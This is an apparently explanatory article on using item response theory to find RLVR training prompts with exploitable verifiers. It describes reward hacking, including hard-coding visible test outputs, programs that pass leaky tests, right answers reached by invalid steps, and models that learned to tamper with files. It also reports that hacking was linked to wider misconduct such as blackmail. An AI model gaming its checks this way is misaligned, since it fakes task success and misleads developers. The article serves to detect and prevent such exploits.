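# Using item response theory to choose reinforcement learning prompts that resist reward exploitation

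## Reinforcement learning rewards, reward hacking and item response theory

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having a program check each answer and rewarding the model for answers that pass. Developers use it mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the outcome. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing. It describes each question by a few numbers, such as its difficulty and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones, and it measures candidates' ability on the same scale as question difficulty.

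An RLVR run draws on hundreds or thousands of training tasks. Some have faulty checkers, and a model can learn to collect reward from them without doing the work. Test makers have long had to find bad questions using little more than a table of who passed which questions. Their methods might also find bad training tasks, but nobody appears to have fitted a full item response model to a training run and tested whether it predicts reward hacking. The evidence therefore has to come from related results.

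### One coding prompt, from rollout to update

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier methods used a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces this model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and no reward otherwise.

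One simple coding prompt is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. It comes with three tests: [3, 1, 2] must give 2, [5, 9, 7] must give 7, and [10, 20] must give 10. The model in training, called the policy, writes a complete attempt, or rollout. It samples words partly at random, so its attempts usually differ. The verifier runs each program on the three tests and returns 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make rewarded rollouts more probable. The policy's pass rate on the prompt is the share of its rollouts that the verifier accepts.

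*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) repeated this loop over many prompts and raised a model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Why a group with identical rewards teaches nothing

How hard should one update push on each rollout? *DeepSeek-R1* and many later projects settle this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes several rollouts on the same prompt and scores each one against the rest of its group. If the rewards in the group are r₁, r₂ and so on, the score of rollout i, called its advantage, is

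Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to produce that rollout again, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the plain words of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model becomes more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, and many versions add a penalty, the KL term, for straying from a reference copy of the model.

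Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the second-largest prompt and three pass. The mean reward is 0.375 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.52, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about 1.21 and each failing one about −0.72. If only one of the eight passes, its advantage is about 2.47. Training therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, which is useful if the program is correct but undesirable if an incorrect program passed the tests.

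Now let all eight pass. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and so is every advantage. The same happens when all eight fail. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, call such a set a silent group: it costs computing time like any other, and it gives the policy no comparison to learn from. (Where a run includes the KL term, that term still produces a gradient, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, but the gradient carries no news about the task.)

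Silent groups are common. When Sha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on prompts picked at random from a pool of 250, 38% of the groups in the first ten steps were silent. A group is most likely to be mixed when the pass rate is one half, which is why developers prefer prompts of medium difficulty.

### When the verifier is wrong

The advantage formula contains only rewards, which are the verifier's verdicts, and has no separate measure of correctness. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

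A verifier can reject a correct response (a false negative) or accept one that does not accomplish the task (a false positive). The false-positive rate is the probability that the verifier accepts a response that deserves no reward. Which mistake is more common depends on what the verifier checks and who built it. Programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for instance when the reference is "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". One audit in the survey found that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. Test suites for code tend to make the opposite mistake, because a few tests cannot cover every input. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found incorrect patches that passed the tests for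 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Language models also serve as verifiers, and some have accepted a response that consisted of a single colon.

The second-largest prompt has such a gap because none of its three test lists contains a repeated number. A program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last element will pass every test each time the policy writes it, yet on [4, 4, 1] it returns 4 when the right answer is 1. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied such errors in MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and stressed that they are persistent. Much of the damage from random verifier errors averages out over training, but a persistent false positive keeps rewarding the same wrong program.

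Reward hacking means earning reward without accomplishing the intended task, and a prompt is exploitable if its verifier accepts some responses that do this. The simplest example in coding is hard-coding the visible tests. If the prompt shows three tests, the policy can write a function that returns 2 for [3, 1, 2], 7 for [5, 9, 7] and 10 for [10, 20], but nothing useful for any other list. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on an arithmetic puzzle, which the models learned to "solve" by tampering with the files, and then gave them ordinary coding problems with up to three visible tests. Among one model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that hard-coded answers or did something similar rose from 4% before training to 41% after it.

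The sorting program is harder to classify because it looks like an honest attempt with a bug. Khalifa and colleagues would not call it hacking just because it passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. Such a program may simply be wrong, so they used a second language model to identify solutions that looked like exploits. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, define hacking more broadly and count every rewarded false positive. The distinction matters for understanding what the policy has learned, but it does not affect the update, which gives the sorting program and the hard-coded one the same advantage if they appear in the same group.

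In mathematics the usual hack is reaching the right final answer by an invalid method. Asked to simplify 16/64, a model might cancel the two sixes and write 1/4, and a checker that reads only the last line would accept it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* and sort such solutions into six types. In the type they call miracle steps, a broken derivation jumps to the correct result. When the model had to answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% for the other types. They suspect that the model had partly memorised these answers. As Gupta and Joshi note, a lucky cancellation counts as a false positive if the designer wants to reward valid reasoning, but not if only the number matters.

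A policy that learns to hack its training prompts may also start to behave badly elsewhere. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model's score for wider misconduct, which covered blackmail and framing a colleague, rose as it began to hack. There was no such rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

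### Item response theory

A test score of eight out of ten means little until one knows how hard the questions were, and the obvious measure of difficulty, the share of candidates who fail, depends on who took the test. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model that separates ability from difficulty, with one number for each candidate and one for each question. Frederic Lord, a researcher at the American testing organisation ETS, had been working on similar models since the 1950s. The statistician Allan Birnbaum added the logistic formula with an allowance for guessing in a 1968 book by Lord and Melvin Novick.

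The course notes *Psychometric Modeling with IRT* contrast two schools that grew out of this work. Followers of Rasch believe that real measurement requires separating ability from difficulty, and they distrust data that do not fit the simple model. Followers of Lord and Birnbaum treat the models as flexible tools and add parameters where needed to fit the data. The search for suspect prompts fits the second school, since a fault in a prompt might show up in the extra parameters.

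Test makers call a question an item and whoever answers it a respondent. In the three-parameter logistic model (3PL), a respondent of ability θ passes an item with probability

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which a respondent would pass half the time if guessing played no part. The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. The guessing parameter c is the chance of passing that remains at very low ability. Ability has no natural zero or unit, so the convention is to set its mean across respondents to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

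Setting c to 0 gives the two-parameter model (2PL), P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). If every item also has the same discrimination a, usually 1, only difficulty b varies between items. The result is the one-parameter model (1PL), which has the same form as Rasch's model: P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

For example, suppose a respondent of average ability (θ = 0) attempts an item with a = 1.5, b = 1 and c = 0.2. The exponent −a(θ − b) is 1.5, and exp(1.5) is about 4.48, so the logistic part is 1/5.48, or about 0.18. The pass probability is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.18, or about 0.35. The table shows the same item at four levels of ability, first with difficulty alone and then with each further parameter.

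| Ability θ | 1PL (b = 1) | 2PL (adds a = 1.5) | 3PL (adds c = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The floor matters most for weak respondents. A very weak respondent passes 1% of the time under the 2PL and 21% under the 3PL, while a strong respondent's pass rate barely changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional reading of the formula, which is that the respondent either knows the answer or guesses, and a guess succeeds with probability c. For a multiple-choice question with four options, the expected value of c is about 0.25, although in practice it is often lower. A coding prompt has no options to guess from, but an exploit that needs little skill could raise the same floor, which is one of several ways hacking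 may distort the curve.

All three models usually assume local independence: once ability is fixed, the result on one item gives no information about the result on another, so the probability of a set of results is the product of their separate probabilities. Five questions about the same reading passage break this assumption, because a candidate who misreads the passage may miss all five. Two coding prompts with the same flaw in their test programs could also break it, because a policy that has found the flaw will pass both for a reason that its general ability does not explain.

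The last piece of theory concerns how much an item tells the tester. Fisher information measures how precisely a response to the item pins down ability, and its general form is

I(θ) = [P′(θ)]² / (P(θ)(1 − P(θ)))

where P′ is the slope of the curve. Under the 2PL the slope is aP(1 − P), and substituting it gives I(θ) = a²P(1 − P). Information is therefore greatest where the respondent passes half the time, and doubling the discrimination quadruples it at a given pass probability. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. For the item in the table, without its floor, information is 0.56 at θ = 1 and 0.34 at θ = 0. The floor lowers it, since a pass might now be a guess. Peh and colleagues give the factor as 1 − c/P, which cuts the 0.34 to 0.14.

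### A training run as a test

In RLVR, the prompt can be treated as the item, the model (or a checkpoint, a copy saved at one stage of training) as the respondent, and the verifier's verdict as the response. A table of verdicts, with checkpoints as rows and prompts as columns, then has the same form as a table of exam results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, makes the same translation for benchmarks and points to an advantage over human testing. Unlike a person, who remembers a repeated question, a model that keeps no memory between attempts can face one prompt as often as the tester likes, so its pass rate on that prompt can be estimated directly. Eight rollouts still give only a rough estimate. If the true pass rate is 0.35, the standard error is about 0.17.

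Training differs from an exam in a way that works against the method. Examiners occasionally mark answers wrongly, but candidates do not sit the paper thousands of times and adapt to those mistakes, as a policy in training roughly does. The item models also have no term for whether a response is true. A 1 in the table means that the verifier accepted the rollout, so the estimated ability is the ability to get rollouts accepted.

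Suppose the current policy passes the second-largest prompt half the time. The usual standard rates this prompt as excellent because nearly every group of eight programs will contain both passes and failures. But in a group with four passes, the passing programs may be correct, may sort the list without handling repeated numbers, or may just hard-code the three expected outputs. The advantages are identical in all three cases. The practical problem is choosing which prompts to train on when the verdict may be wrong.

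## Collecting rollouts and estimating the item parameters

Fitting an item response model means using a table of verdicts to estimate a curve for each prompt that relates the chance of passing to ability. How well this works depends mostly on which respondents the developer chooses, because estimating the curve requires results from respondents at more than one level of ability.

### Why one policy is not enough

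Suppose a developer freezes the policy and samples a thousand rollouts on the second-largest prompt, and 35% pass. This estimates the pass rate to within a few percentage points, but very different item response curves fit it equally well. The table shows three of these curves, with the policy at ability 0.

| Curve | Pass rate at θ = −2 | At θ = 0 | At θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL, b = 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
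| 2PL, a = 1.5, b = 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 3PL, a = 1.5, b = 0.98, c = 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

Rollouts from a much weaker respondent would help to show whether the floor, c, is real, because that respondent should pass about one time in five if it is and almost never if it is not. Another thousand rollouts from the same policy would not help. Even with perfect data and known abilities, estimating a prompt's a and b requires pass rates at two levels of ability, and estimating c as well requires three.

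Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, estimate each prompt's probability of success for a single model from 50 generations, treating each generation as an independent draw. They argue that this can be a better measure of difficulty than one pooled over many models, since a question that is easy for one model may be hard for another. They are probably right for a developer who only wants to know which prompts will give the current policy a mixture of passes and failures. An item model becomes useful when the developer also wants to know how the pass rate changes with ability, or whether weak respondents pass too often.

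### Choosing the respondents

The easiest respondents to obtain are checkpoints of one training run, which most developers save anyway. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think on the same 76 tasks with the same scoring, though it did not use an item response model. Thirteen of the checkpoints came from intermediate steps of the RLVR stage, between step 50 and step 1,375. Each checkpoint gave one deterministic answer per task. To fit an item response model for use in training, developers would instead sample several answers per task, as training does.

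Checkpoints show how the chance of passing changes as this particular policy trains, which is the information needed to select prompts. But many things change together during a run. If the policy gets better at programming between steps 200 and 600 and also learns that a test program never includes inputs with repeated numbers, either change could explain a higher pass rate. Practice on the prompt itself could also explain it, so it is safer to use prompts that the checkpoints have not trained on. Neighbouring checkpoints are also very similar, so 16 of them provide less information than 16 unrelated models.

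Runs that differ only in their random seed help separate luck from ability. Two such runs at step 600 will usually have similar abilities, so they add little to the spread of abilities used to estimate a slope. But if one passes a prompt 90% of the time and the other 20%, and they do equally well on other prompts, general ability doesn't explain the difference. One run may have found an exploit that the other hasn't.

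Models from other families give the widest range of ability. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, chose 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters. They ranked the candidates by general capability, divided the ranking into roughly equal intervals, took one model from each and added a few from the top and bottom. Choosing models at random or by popularity could easily leave out the least capable ones.

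The drawback of using outside models is that item parameters describe the group that took the test. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, points out that an ability of 0 is only the average of the calibration sample, so a different sample moves the zero. Slopes can change too. A prompt may separate large models from small ones because only the large ones know a certain library, but fail to separate two checkpoints of a policy that knew the library before the run began.

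A reasonable compromise is to use checkpoints from two or three seeds, which keep the estimates relevant to the policy, and a handful of outside models, including some clearly weaker than the policy, to widen the range of ability. All of them should be run with the same prompt format, length limit and verifier as in training. Sampling temperature also matters. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) list it among the influences on a response that their item response model doesn't account for.

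### How many rollouts to collect

If a respondent's true pass rate is p, the standard error of the rate observed in k rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/k). At p = 0.5, that is about 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.06 with 64. An observed rate of one half in a normal training group of 8 is therefore compatible with a true pass rate from about 0.15 to 0.85.

Estimating a prompt's discrimination, or slope, takes more rollouts than estimating its pass rate. For example, suppose two respondents' abilities are known to differ by 1, and their pass rates on a prompt are 0.3 and 0.7. On the logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), these rates are −0.85 and 0.85, which gives a discrimination of about 1.7. With 8 rollouts per respondent, the standard error of this estimate is about 1.1, so the slope might be almost flat or very steep. Using 64 rollouts per respondent reduces the standard error to about 0.4.

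Estimating a respondent's ability is easier because all the prompts contribute. Zhang and colleagues split the variance of an average score into random sampling variance, which shrinks with more rollouts per prompt, and variance between prompts, which shrinks only with more prompts. Suppose the pass rates of 250 prompts have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. By their formula, the standard error of the average score is 0.032 with one rollout per prompt, 0.021 with eight and 0.019 with 64. Rollouts beyond the eighth therefore improve the estimates for each prompt but barely improve the estimate for the respondent.

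Catching rare exploits requires more rollouts. If the policy uses an exploit in a fraction q of its rollouts, at least one of k rollouts contains it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. For an exploit in 1% of rollouts, this probability is 8% with 8 rollouts, 47% with 64 and 95% with 300. Even if a rollout did contain the exploit, the table of verdicts would record it only as another pass, so somebody would have to read the accepted rollout to recognise the exploit.

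Pooling rollouts across respondents reduces the number needed from each model to find a rare exploit. Sun and colleagues collected up to 32 rollouts per question from each of their 12 models, for a total of up to 384. If every model used an exploit in 1% of its rollouts, 384 rollouts would have a 98% chance of containing it at least once. The same design would require up to 384,000 rollouts for a pool of 1,000 prompts. A developer with less compute could collect eight rollouts per respondent for every prompt and use larger samples only for prompts that look odd.

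### From verdicts to curves

Prompts that every respondent passes, or every respondent fails, are left out of the fit because their difficulty could lie anywhere beyond the range of the sample. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) removed 85 of 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of expert-level questions, because all 29 of their models had failed them. In a training pool, it would be better to set such prompts aside than to delete them, because a prompt that every respondent passes may be easy or may have a verifier that accepts almost anything.

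The next step is to fix the scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives the rule that all the probabilities stay the same if we subtract any number μ from every ability and difficulty, divide the results by any positive s, and multiply every discrimination by s. For example, if θ = 0, b = 1 and a = 1.5, the term a(θ − b) is −1.5. With μ = 1 and s = 2, the values become θ = −0.5, b = 0 and a = 3, and the term is still −1.5. Setting the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 by convention removes the ambiguity. In the 1PL, the common slope already fixes the unit, so only the zero needs a convention.

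The fit then looks for the parameters that make the observed verdicts most probable. If a respondent passes r of its n rollouts on a prompt, and the model predicts a pass probability P, that cell of the table adds

r log P + (n − r) log(1 − P)

to the log-likelihood. Joint maximum likelihood estimates every ability and every item parameter from this sum. In practice it can alternate: hold the abilities still and fit a small logistic regression for each prompt, then hold the prompts still and update each respondent, and repeat.

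Marginal maximum likelihood treats abilities as draws from a normal distribution and averages over them. The usual algorithm is expectation-maximisation (EM). It uses the current curves to compute how plausible each ability level is for each respondent, refits every curve with those plausibilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Truong and colleagues describe it as the popular choice in the literature.

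Bayesian methods add priors, which define in advance which parameter values are plausible, and produce a distribution for each parameter instead of one number. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from that distribution but is slow. Variational inference is faster because it fits a simpler distribution instead, but it can understate the uncertainty. An optimiser's output can also be unreliable. In one model from *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an analysis of a popular multiple-choice benchmark, the intervals were about ten times narrower than robust standard errors, and two of nine estimated effects changed sign when the optimiser ran for longer. Those estimates were deliberately left out of the paper's reported results.

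Suspect prompts can distort the fit because they help determine the ability estimates used to evaluate them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) addresses this by fitting in two stages. The first stage uses only questions on which stronger models tend to do better, and fits a simple model with one discrimination parameter for each subset of the benchmark and difficulties between −2 and 2. The second stage holds the resulting abilities fixed and estimates parameters for all 19,164 questions. In RLVR, the first stage could use only prompts with carefully checked verifiers, so that passing a leaky test program would not count as evidence of skill.

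### Checking the fit

The most direct check is to hide part of the table, fit the model to the rest and predict the hidden verdicts. Truong and colleagues did this with 172 language models and 22 datasets, hiding 20% of the responses. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a 1PL with one ability per language model averaged 0.83. AUC measures only how well the predictions are ordered, so a developer should also compare predicted pass rates with observed ones. Among cells with a prediction near 0.3, for example, about 30% of rollouts should pass.

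Refitting the IRT model from different starting values and with one respondent left out also helps show whether the estimates are stable. Sun and colleagues repeated their 1PL fits, leaving out one respondent model at a time, and concluded that 12 models were enough for stable difficulty estimates.

All of these item response models assume that a single ability explains the results. When Truong and colleagues gave each language model a separate ability for every dataset, AUC on hidden responses rose only from 0.83 to 0.87. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* compared a single ability with separate abilities for scientific and other subjects. The two-ability version predicted hidden responses better, and the difference was far too large to be chance, but it raised the probability given to a typical response by only about 0.03%. The two abilities correlated at 0.965.

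With few respondents, apparent extra abilities can be noise. Sharma and colleagues found that subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of their HLE results. When they simulated 29 models with only one ability, the labels still explained 3.1% on average, and more than 4.2% in 5% of simulations. The observed 3.5% was therefore not evidence of separate subject abilities, although they could not rule out small differences.

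A single-ability model may fit capability tests better than it fits other kinds of tests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that one common factor explained just 47% of the variance between models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. A policy's tendency to exploit verifiers might likewise vary separately from its coding skill, and that variation would then distort the item parameters estimated with a single-ability model.

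### Discrimination estimates in small samples

A prompt's discrimination, a, cannot be estimated by maximum likelihood when every respondent above some ability passes and every one below it fails. Suppose that ability is θ = 1, and the two respondents nearest it have abilities of 0.9 and 1.1. With b = 1, the model gives each of their results a probability of 0.62 when a = 5 and 0.99 when a = 50, and larger values of a fit better still. The likelihood has no maximum, so the estimate grows until the software stops. Such splits happen by chance when there are few respondents, and more often when each respondent answers only once.

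This happened in the HLE study, which used 29 models that each gave one answer per question. The median discrimination was about 1.5, but between 14% and 26% of the estimates exceeded 5, depending on the random starting values. Sharma and colleagues then capped the estimates at 5. A cap stops a few prompts from dominating later calculations, but it cannot recover their true discriminations.

Discrimination estimates can be unreliable even with many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split up to 192 models into random halves and fitted a 2PL to each half. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked the same items in the other. The items kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on the similar HarmBench, largely because the selection had favored items whose estimates were inflated by chance. With priors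 on the discrimination and the intercept, the figures rose to 68% and 76%, while most of the other estimates barely changed. Such priors are essential for a developer who picks prompts by discrimination.

These studies used one answer per model and question. Repeated rollouts would reduce the problem, because a respondent that passes an item 30% of the time is direct evidence that the item's curve is not a step. But more rollouts would not fill in missing levels of ability or ensure that a slope estimated from one set of models holds for another.

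Discrimination may also depend on incidental features of a question. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted IRT models to the same test questions separately in several languages. The rank correlation between the discriminations in two languages averaged about 0.10 on both the mathematics benchmark MGSM and the broader MMLU. The paper attributes this low correlation to the wording in each language, though noise in the estimates could also explain some of it. Either way, a discrimination measured on one version of a prompt is weak evidence of the discrimination of another version.

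A prompt with almost no discrimination also has an unreliable difficulty estimate. Software often fits the line aθ + d and then computes the difficulty as b = −d/a. If d = 0.5, a slope of 0.5 gives a difficulty of −1 and a slope of 0.05 gives −10, although both curves are nearly flat and predict similar pass rates for average respondents. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that one such item can dominate the average difficulty of a subject.

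When there are very few respondents, item-rest correlation is a simpler substitute. It is the correlation, across respondents, between their results on one prompt and their average on all the others. Suppose five checkpoints average 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 on the other prompts. A prompt that they pass at rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 has an item-rest correlation of 0.99. One that they pass at rates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 has a correlation of −0.22, so general ability does not explain which checkpoints pass it.

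The measure needs no iterative fit and cannot diverge to infinity, but it is still noisy. With seven respondents, an unrelated prompt would typically score between about −0.4 and 0.4.

*Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), with 11 models, combined a regularised 2PL with a correlation of this kind, and compared the three best models with the three worst as a further check. It also inspected items with negative slopes, on which stronger models did worse. Many programs hide such items by forcing the slope *a* to be positive, so it is worth computing item-rest correlations before fitting any model.

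### Why the guessing parameter is the hardest to estimate

The guessing parameter is the probability that a respondent with very low ability answers correctly. Most samples contain few such respondents, so the estimate may depend heavily on the prior. Choi gives an example using 1,000 people's answers to five questions from the Law School Admission Test. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For the easiest question, the estimated guessing parameter was 0.32 with a prior concentrated around 0.2, but 0.82 with a uniform prior.

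Over 92% of the sample had answered that question correctly. Only wrong answers from low-ability people can show that the floor is low, and the sample contained hardly any. Choi's simulations showed the same pattern. Switching priors moved the floor estimate by 0.21 on average when more than 90% of people answered an item correctly, but by only 0.002 when fewer than 60% did. Increasing the number of items from 4 to 40 did not help, because other items carry no information about a given item's floor, but going from 1,000 people to 64,000 cut the sensitivity to the prior from 0.31 to 0.03. Choi's model puts ability on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the floor somewhat easier to estimate, and the ordinary 3PL did worse in a direct comparison.

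For RLVR, this suggests allocating rollouts to weak respondents. If a respondent whose ability is far below a prompt's difficulty passes 21% of its rollouts, the standard error of that rate is 0.14 with 8 rollouts and 0.05 with 64. But the respondent must not be too weak, because a model that cannot write a valid program will fail even a prompt with a carelessly written test suite, and the estimated floor will be zero.

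Many test makers choose the guessing floor c themselves instead of estimating it. Sharpnack and Lo (2026), in *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM*, do this for Duolingo vocabulary test questions because c and ability are hard to estimate together. In one task, people decide whether a string is a real English word. Blind guessing should succeed half the time, yet the best predictions came from a floor of 0.1 for real words and 0 for invented ones. Raising the floor for real words to 0.3 changed the prediction error only from 0.5134 to 0.5137. When c affects prediction error this little, a fitted value of 0.3 is poor evidence that a real floor exists.

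The name "guessing parameter" can also mislead. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) cautions that a language model's floor may come from memorised answers, prompt format or learned shortcuts. An exploit would be another possible source, and the parameter's value alone would not show that an exploit was the cause.

### Predicting difficulty from the text of a prompt

A newly written prompt has no rollouts, so Truong and colleagues estimate its difficulty from its text. They pass each question through Llama-3-8B, which turns it into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula converts the list into a difficulty. On their 22 datasets, these predicted difficulties explained the models' responses about as well as difficulties estimated from the responses themselves.

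Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, are less optimistic, partly because they distrust AUC for this purpose. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task, so a predictor can score well without using any information about the tasks. In their data, giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715, giving each task its benchmark's average produced 0.806, and using difficulties estimated from actual results produced 0.937. This objection may apply less to the 2025 result, where most of the predictive power came from differences between questions. But that predictor was also given a description of each dataset, so it could have gained a good deal from learning which datasets were hard.

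Krsteski and Meyer instead measured how well predictions ordered tasks by difficulty within a benchmark, using 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks for AI agents. Their measure was rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. Their best predictor combined the task description and its structure with several language models' uncertainty while reading a reasoning trace about the task. It reached 0.399 when trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on a benchmark left out of training. If difficulties are roughly normal, those figures correspond to ordering about 64% and 58% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

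The main argument for such predictions is that they use fewer tokens than rollouts. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would use 100 million tokens, while their features would use about 4 million. An order that is right 58% of the time could help decide which new prompts to try first but is too inaccurate to replace rollouts. A prompt's text also usually leaves out its verifier's faults, so a predicted difficulty is closer to how hard the task looks than to how hard it is to get a program accepted.

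Sharpnack and Lo trained models on 468 items to predict difficulty and discrimination. Using 15 simple features, such as word frequency and length, worked better than every version that used embeddings from the language model BERT, because the embeddings had too many dimensions for so few items. A developer with a few hundred calibrated prompts would probably have the same problem.

### Which model to use

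The evidence on whether discrimination is worth estimating is mixed. Truong and colleagues found that the 2PL and 3PL predicted hidden responses no better than the 1PL, and attributed this to the limited number of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, with a similar number of models, found that the 2PL fitted better than the 1PL on all eight benchmarks. The findings differ partly because the studies used different tests. A statistical comparison can detect that slopes differ even when the estimated slopes are too noisy to improve predictions. The data also differed, since many models in the larger collection had answered only some of the questions.

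The choice of IRT model hardly matters for ranking language models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) preferred the 2PL on standard criteria, but the abilities estimated with the two IRT models correlated at 0.977. This result may not carry over to finding bad prompts, which depends on the item parameters themselves.

The table gives a working rule. Its boundaries are a judgement based on these benchmark studies, since nobody has established them for training runs.

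| Respondents | What to estimate for each prompt | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen policy | Pass rate and its standard error | Any claim about slope or floor |
| Up to about ten, with different abilities | Item-rest correlation, and 1PL difficulty if it survives leaving one out | Free discriminations |
| About ten to a hundred | 1PL difficulty, with a 2PL under strong priors to pick out flat prompts | Ranking prompts by exact discrimination |
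| More than a hundred | 2PL with priors, if split halves agree | A free guessing parameter for every prompt |

Estimating the 3PL depends less on the total sample size than on having suitable weak respondents. The model is worth trying on a prompt if several respondents with ability well below the prompt's difficulty can still write valid programs and have made at least 64 attempts each. The developer should then fit it under two different priors for c, and return to the 2PL if the estimates disagree. For most coding prompts, the observed pass rate of those weak respondents will be easier to interpret than a fitted c.

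## What difficulty, discrimination and guessing can reveal about an exploitable prompt

An exploit lets some responses pass that would otherwise have failed, which changes the prompt's curve. How the curve changes depends on which respondents use the exploit and how often it works for them. No single parameter therefore identifies an exploitable prompt, although each one shifts predictably for a given pattern of exploit use.

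### How an exploit changes the curve

Let S(θ) be the probability that a rollout from a respondent of ability θ solves the task. Let h(θ) be the probability that the verifier accepts a rollout that does not solve it. If the verifier also accepts every correct solution, the probability of reward is

R(θ) = S(θ) + (1 − S(θ))h(θ)

On the prompt that asks for the second-largest number, h is the share of incorrect programs that pass all three tests, whether they mishandle repeated numbers or hard-code the answers.

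If S follows a 2PL and h equals a constant c at every ability, the formula becomes R = c + (1 − c)S, which is the 3PL. The guessing parameter then equals the verifier's false-positive rate on this prompt. Peh and colleagues derive the same result for job tests that let people use an AI assistant. In their model, a candidate who cannot do the task submits the assistant's own answer, and the guessing parameter is the success rate of that strategy.

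Take a prompt with a = 1.5, b = 0 and h = 0.2.

| Ability θ | True success | Reward | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 80% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1% |

The flaw causes most of its harm while the policy is weak. At an ability of θ = −2, four out of five rewarded rollouts are wrong, and training reinforces all of them.

A developer who draws a 2PL through the two end points gets a ≈ 1.1 and b ≈ −0.9, so the flawed prompt looks like a sound one that is easier and less discriminating. The middle respondent would expose the mistake, because this curve predicts a pass rate of 0.74 at θ = 0 and the real rate is 0.60. But fitting software uses all the points and spreads the error among them. With equal numbers of rollouts at the three abilities, the maximum-likelihood 2PL has a ≈ 1.0 and b ≈ −0.7, and predicts pass rates of 0.21, 0.66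 and 0.93. The largest error is 0.06, which is about the standard error of a pass rate measured with 64 rollouts. A very weak respondent would be more useful, because at θ = −4 the real pass rate would still be 20%, while the fitted 2PL predicts less than 4%.

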